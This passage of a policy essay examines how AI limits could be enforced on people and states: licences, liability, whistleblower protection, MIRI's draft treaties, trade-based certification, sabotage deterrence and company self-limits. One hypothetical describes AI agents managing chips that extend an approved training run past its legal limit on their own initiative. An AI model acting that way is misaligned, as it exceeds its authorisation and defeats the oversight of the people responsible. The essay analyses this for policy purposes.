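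American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it after only 81 people had taken it. Most software engineers didn't need a licence, because states generally exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. An exam for AI researchers would also be hard to write, because they still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. Structural engineers, by contrast, agree on how to calculate the load on a walkway.

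A narrower licence, required only of those who approve or run very large training runs, would avoid some of these problems. It would resemble reactor operators' licences and affect perhaps a few hundred people. The forty engineers would lose their livelihoods if they took part in a forbidden run, and A's regulator would have their names.

A stricter approach is to ban people from certain work. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the biologist He Jiankui to three years in prison for creating gene-edited babies, and the authorities barred him from working in human reproductive medicine. After his release he returned to gene-editing research, which the ban did not cover. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning Americans from doing AI research in China. Some draft treaties would ban certain kinds of AI research for everyone. Such a ban could apply even to a mathematician who has an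 idea for a more efficient algorithm but no chips to test it on.

Free speech is a serious obstacle to such bans in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the constitution protects computer source code as speech. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Lying to a regulator has little protection, and courts would probably also let Congress regulate running 58,500 chips for 100 days, because that is conduct. They would probably treat a paper describing a new training method as speech, which Congress mostly can't restrict.

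### Too many culprits, or none

A prosecutor may struggle to punish any one person for what a company did when many engineers each contributed a small part. The British statements of responsibility address this fairly well because they specify in advance who must prevent a breach. They work only if the named person has real authority, since a company could otherwise nominate someone it is willing to lose.

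Junior staff are also easier to convict. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the only person American prosecutors charged was Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot accused of deceiving regulators. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In Volkswagen's diesel fraud, American courts sentenced an engineer to 40 months and a mid-level manager to seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

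An AI executive could leave the country to avoid liability, or move before breaking any rule. Engineers could leave too, as some did when American chip rules forced them to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. The company would still need chips, investors and customers, which are harder to move. A law that applied to anyone who sold a model in the country would reduce the advantage of leaving, but it would not bring back someone willing to give up that market.

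AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies, so an offence may occur without any person choosing to commit it. Suppose the chief executive in the invented case had approved a legal 45-day run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations. AI agents managing the company's chips then extended it to 100 days because the model was still improving. Nobody knowingly broke the limit. Under a recklessness standard, the chief executive would be guilty only if they had seen the agents do something similar before and left them in charge. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, the chief executive would be guilty for failing to prevent the extension.

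A law could also require a person to approve every run above a certain size and any extension of it. This is practical for the largest runs because they are rare, but it would not work for ordinary code changes. An engineer who had to approve thousands of changes a day would stop reading them, so holding that engineer liable would mostly create a scapegoat.

When no human is at fault, a government may only be able to compensate the victims. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault schemes that would pay people harmed by AI agents without having to establish who was to blame. Such schemes compensate victims quickly, but they deter nobody unless developers pay into the fund according to the risks they take.

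### Employees as witnesses

The forty engineers in the invented case are also forty potential witnesses. If each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the run, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

If 40 engineers feared prison for their own part in a violation, and the chance that each would report it fell to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one would report it would fall to 33 per cent. The true figures would differ because colleagues influence one another, but making every engineer liable could plainly do a regulator more harm through lost evidence than good through deterrence.

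Legislators can reduce this problem by protecting people who come forward. American pilots can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. The programme has received more than two million reports since 1976. An AI law could give the same protection to people who report accidental breaches, and immunity to the first engineer who reports a deliberate one.

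Employees also need protection from their employer. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

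This part of SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which may leave out most of the forty engineers. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the authorities, but much dangerous AI work breaks no law. The EU's whistleblower rules cover reports of breaches of the AI Act and sometimes protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to act.

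Companies can also use money to keep employees quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave evidence at the Senate hearing in September, had refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

British regulators have penalised an executive personally for putting whistleblowers' evidence at risk. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters criticising a colleague he had hired. The regulators fined him £642,430.

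### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

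*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes a letter in which the researchers gave their account to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the group it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They fear the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

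OpenAI denies this. It said on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It has not disclosed what information the three shared, so outsiders can't tell whether they exposed something a company could reasonably keep secret, such as a security weakness.

SB 53 might not have helped them even if their account is entirely correct, because METR is a private organisation and the law protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. A legislature could add approved outside evaluators to that list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. Researchers could then answer an investigator's questions without guessing which answers might get them fired.

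## Whom would a treaty limiting AI bind, and what happens when a state breaks it?

A safety researcher who reports a forbidden training run needs a government that wants to stop it. If the researcher's own government ordered the run or chose to ignore it, other countries have to apply the pressure. A treaty would settle in advance what those countries may do. The strictest published drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group. MIRI expects *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

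### Two drafts from the same institute

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a different version.

Both drafts place the main duties on states. Each member would promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or let anyone else do so on its territory. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³. Each member would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared site where inspectors could monitor it. Companies could no longer use their chips for large training runs, but their duties would come from national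 law.

These limits are strict. The run in the invented case would pass the training limit of 10²⁴ operations after 12 hours, and DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 would have been illegal. The cap on unmonitored chips makes the training limit harder to evade, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need five years to reach it.

The drafts differ mainly in who takes the decisions and how closely officials would watch researchers.

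| | Website draft | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states, including the Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| Voting | Usually by majority, with no vetoes | Every member must agree |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
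| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the most power because no agreement could work without them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The veto in their version would seriously weaken detection, because inspectors could not visit a suspected American site unless the American government agreed, or a Chinese site unless China did. Each country would have to rely on its own spies to watch the other. Under the website draft, eight council members could send inspectors to an American army base over American objections. That would improve detection, but the American government has refused to accept much weaker powers over its officials, and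 Baruch's plan of 1946 failed partly because of disagreement over the veto.

### What researchers would face

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve in four years what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. Both drafts therefore restrict research as well as training. The website draft restricts research on better training methods, more efficient chips and any approach to AI other than machine learning. The November version is narrower and exempts work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

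The research rules would affect individuals through relay enforcement, in which each country would need an agency that penalises people and organisations for restricted research, severely enough to deter them. Neither draft sets the penalties, so one country might fine a researcher for work that would mean ten years in prison elsewhere. Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still lack basic laws to implement it after 28 years, and a determined AI researcher could look for a country with similar gaps in its AI laws.

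The website draft also suggests monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, even if they have broken no rule. Because the treaty has no end date, officials could monitor someone for decades over a job they left before the treaty existed. Scher and colleagues drop the monitoring of whereabouts. They also let a researcher's home government supervise interviews by foreign officials, to prevent mistreatment. But a witness is unlikely to describe a secret programme in front of officials from their own government.

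Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could misuse all this, but they argue that unrestricted development is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also think the task is manageable, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a handful of people trying a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

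Both drafts include a note suggesting that countries might go further and extend the idea of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". Most researchers would deny any such intent, because they expect the technology to help people. Under the drafts, states are to assume that anyone who trains above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That assumption may be sensible for inspectors, but a criminal court could hardly rely on it to convict someone.

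### From a complaint to an air strike

Any member that suspects another could demand an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the council ordered an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. These deadlines are very short by nuclear standards, but the hypothetical run would reach 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, in the five days allowed for an answer. The treaty would therefore depend on inspectors finding undeclared chips before anyone used them.

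If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members would normally have to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but they could skip these steps in an emergency. A single member could attack on "credible evidence" without the council's permission. The others would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

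Hamilton thought every breach in a union of states would involve a state of war, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI openly accept that risk in their draft treaty. They argue that spelling out the threat of force makes it a better deterrent and makes the violence easier to limit. Their rules forbid an attacker to annex territory or change the regime, and require it to stop once the danger has passed.

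The weak point is that the attacker judges the evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq had mostly destroyed years earlier. A review after the bombing would come too late to correct such a mistake. The drafts also allow attacks on countries that never joined. The stated basis is the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter mentions that right only for cases where an armed attack occurs, and few governments would count a training run as one.

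A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it refused, it would be much like North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention some ways to make leaving harder. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Governments could also put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

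These devices deserve more attention than the drafts give them, because they would let members coerce a state without an army. Congress and the EU have enforced rules on states by withholding money, and a licence that expires would work similarly. But it would not stop a government that had made or hidden chips without the locks. The great powers might also reject a switch that a rival could use, or a hacker could steal, during a war.

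### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a milder system that relies on trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. For example, a country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the company training it, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 chips. MIRI's drafts would make training above 10²⁴ operations illegal.

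The organisation would certify countries rather than companies because an international inspector who checked a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety might learn its training methods and pass them to a rival. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspection to national regulators, who can also respond faster. A country too small to have its own experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

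Certified countries would refuse to import any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop selling AI chips to that country. Enforcement usually suffers because each government would rather leave the cost of punishing a violator to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from a violator would lose its own certificate, so punishing violators would become the default. The same rule makes the system fragile, because if one very large market left, other countries might follow rather than lose its trade.

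The plan copies three existing bodies:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and other countries can use its standards to decide whose planes may land.
- The International Maritime Organization audits countries' compliance with shipping rules. Ports may turn away or detain ships from a country that falls short.
- The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

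Mexican aviation is an example of this pressure. In May 2021 American officials decided that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of international standards, and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its law and regained its rating in September 2023. The sanction applied to every Mexican airline, including any that flew safely, but it gave them a reason to press their government for a better regulator. In the invented case, if A's regulator ignored the forbidden run, A's other AI companies would have the same reason to complain.

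According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell as a result. North Korea has been on the task force's blacklist for more than a decade, which suggests that blacklisting works when governments want foreign business.

The import ban would be harder to apply to AI than to planes. A port official can see which flag a ship flies, but a customs officer can't see whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. The ban would work best on AI services that a company sells openly under its own name, and it would hardly affect a developer that kept its model for internal use.

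Governments have not created the organisation. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would start the process and that countries would settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain's summit in November 2023 instead produced a declaration about risks. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, which reports on evidence but does not certify anyone.

The plan also leaves out AI that a state builds for its army or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues thought companies would create the first serious risks and that military agreements would take longer. But a government that wanted to escape the standards could move a project from a company to the army.

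### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which describes how states could restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. Each government would expect this and hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

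A government could begin by spying on a rival's AI project and then quietly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or the cooling system, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The threat is aimed at governments, but it would give them a reason to restrain their own companies, since a foreign power might attack a private data centre too.

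Sabotage deters in a different way from a fine, because it mainly stops the offender from getting what it wanted. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on a project that it expects to be worth $1 trillion if it succeeds. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage ruins it. The project is a bad bet only if

(1 − q) × $1 trillion < $10 billion

which requires *q* to be above 99 per cent. Sabotage has rarely been that reliable. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Repeated attacks could still buy time, which may be worth a great deal to governments that need it to negotiate or make AI safer.

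Critics also doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, pointed out in 2025 that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody knows which training run would give a country a decisive lead. A government might strike too late, or too early and hit an ordinary project. It might also misjudge how much damage a strike would do, because a rival can keep copies of a model and spread its chips over several sites.

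An attack on a nuclear power could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent, so governments would hesitate to bomb a building in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. A covert cyberattack is less dangerous, but the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault, repair the damage and carry on without learning that anyone wanted it to stop.

### Limits that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies could also set limits without waiting for governments. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

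OpenAI's proposal gives companies a duty but sets no penalty for breaking it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) thinks it amounts to no limits at all. OpenAI says that it paused its most advanced training in September "at a real competitive cost". The same kind of disadvantage made American states stop paying Congress when other states did not pay.

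OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct next word (strictly, each piece of a word) the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. A limit would therefore forbid companies to go below a certain number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR who prefers perplexity to compute alone, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

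Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's scores and offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. It covers only the initial training on text, not *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A company at the limit could put more effort into that stage and build a much stronger model with the same score.

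Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI's proposal on who would check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with much the same access as its own risk assessors, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. That should make cheating harder to hide, but evaluators can only expose a broken promise. A court could not fine the company unless a contract or law made the promise binding.

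A firmer agreement might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and in the worst cases executives can go to prison for up to ten years. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings.

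Under OpenAI's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company adopts the limits individually. This is legally safer than coordinating, since companies may generally make the same choice independently, but each could later change its mind. Legislators could solve both problems, the legal risk of coordinating and the freedom to back out, by writing the limits into law. But the law would bind only companies within their jurisdiction, and no agreement among companies would bind an army.

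### A government's own secret project

Suppose A's government carries out the hypothetical run itself, in a data centre on an army base. The army owns the chips, the engineers hold security clearances, and A tells the treaty's inspectors that the base is used for weather forecasting. How much of Hamilton and Madison's argument would still apply?

Their claim that states yield only to force is too strong in general, but it is closer to the truth here. Congress could make U.S. states raise the drinking age because no governor thought a lower age was vital to the state's survival. A's leaders may believe that the model will decide the next war, and if so, they would accept years of sanctions to get it. Pressure would work better before the project began, while A still needed foreign chips.

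A state could also hide a banned AI project. The closest precedent is the biological weapons programme of the Soviet Union, which helped to write the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove the scale of the programme for another decade. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992, and no court tried any of the officials responsible.

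The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, so an AI treaty with inspectors should do better. The hypothetical training run would also be hard to hide, because its 58,500 chips need roughly 80 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. But State A could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days with about 300 chips, which would use about as much power as one or two large supermarkets. Smugglers have probably brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so a government could surely hide 300 at home.

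Violations would probably spread from state to state, as Hamilton predicted, and suspicion alone might be enough to start them. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their choice would depend on what they thought superintelligence would do. A government that thought the winner would rule the world would have an urgent reason to start its own project, while one convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by following the first violator.

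Courts can compel individuals, but no court could easily reach A's officials and engineers. A's police work for the government that ordered the run. The International Criminal Court's statute doesn't make such a run a crime, and the court cannot make arrests itself. Other countries could arrest these people abroad if those countries had passed the necessary laws. But people running a secret army project seldom need to travel, and many governments already restrict where such people may go.

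Enforcement would then have to fall on the state, and its success would depend heavily on the state's size and allies. If A were a small country without nuclear weapons, it would have little chance of resisting the United States and China acting together. Madison called that kind of coercion practicable but dreadful. If A were the United States or China, no coalition could disarm it without risking nuclear war. Madison thought coercion utterly impracticable against members that strong.

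A's allies might fight for it. Hamilton expected the states to defend one another, because each feared that the union's army would come for it next. An armed attack on an American data centre could bring in NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. If they also promised in an AI treaty not to count such strikes as aggression, the two commitments would conflict. But a dangerous model could kill its builder's allies too, whereas a state behind on its payments to Congress endangered nobody. Allies who shared MIRI's fears might be the first to demand that A stop, and those who expected a share of the benefits would probably help to hide the project.

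A state's friends do not always fight for it when it is attacked. Russia and China condemned the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 but sent no forces to defend it. Neither had promised to, and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### Scientists who leave

Other governments may be unable to arrest A's engineers, but they can invite them to defect. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Within months British and American diplomats confronted Moscow with his evidence. Iraq revealed far more about its biological weapons after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

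MIRI's drafts are meant to encourage people to report violations. Members would have to offer asylum to anyone who did so in good faith, and to their family, and help them travel safely. Members could not prosecute them for reporting, and confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from speaking. Scher and colleagues point out that existing nuclear treaties give informants no comparable protection from their own governments. They are more hesitant about paying informants, because governments may see this as bribing citizens to betray their country.

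Scher and colleagues cite American laws that allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year from 1949 and offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists in 1992. If only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced AI work, a scheme of that size could take all of them. Even a few departures could slow the project as well as reveal it. Visas also avoid most of the harm that sanctions do to other people in A.

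Offering jobs at home can work too. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, which gave them less reason to sell their skills to another country. An AI treaty would put many researchers out of work at once, and a salary might keep more of them away from secret projects than the threat of prison would, but only if their government lets them take the money.

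Defectors face severe risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear reactor, gave photographs of its secret weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. An Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where other agents drugged him and shipped him home, and he spent 18 years in prison. Hussein Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam Hussein promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. A's government could also hold an engineer's parents or children to keep the engineer silent, and foreign asylum would not protect relatives who could not leave.

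Threatening every participant with prosecution for crimes against humanity would make matters worse, because an engineer who had already worked on the run would fear a trial abroad as well as revenge at home. The drafts protect people from punishment for reporting, but do not clearly give them immunity for what they did before. Promising immunity to anyone who left early and told everything they knew would give engineers a reason to come forward quickly.

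The number of possible defectors may also shrink as AI systems do more of the research. If each engineer again had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the project, cutting the team from forty to ten would lower the chance that anyone did so from 87 to 40 per cent.
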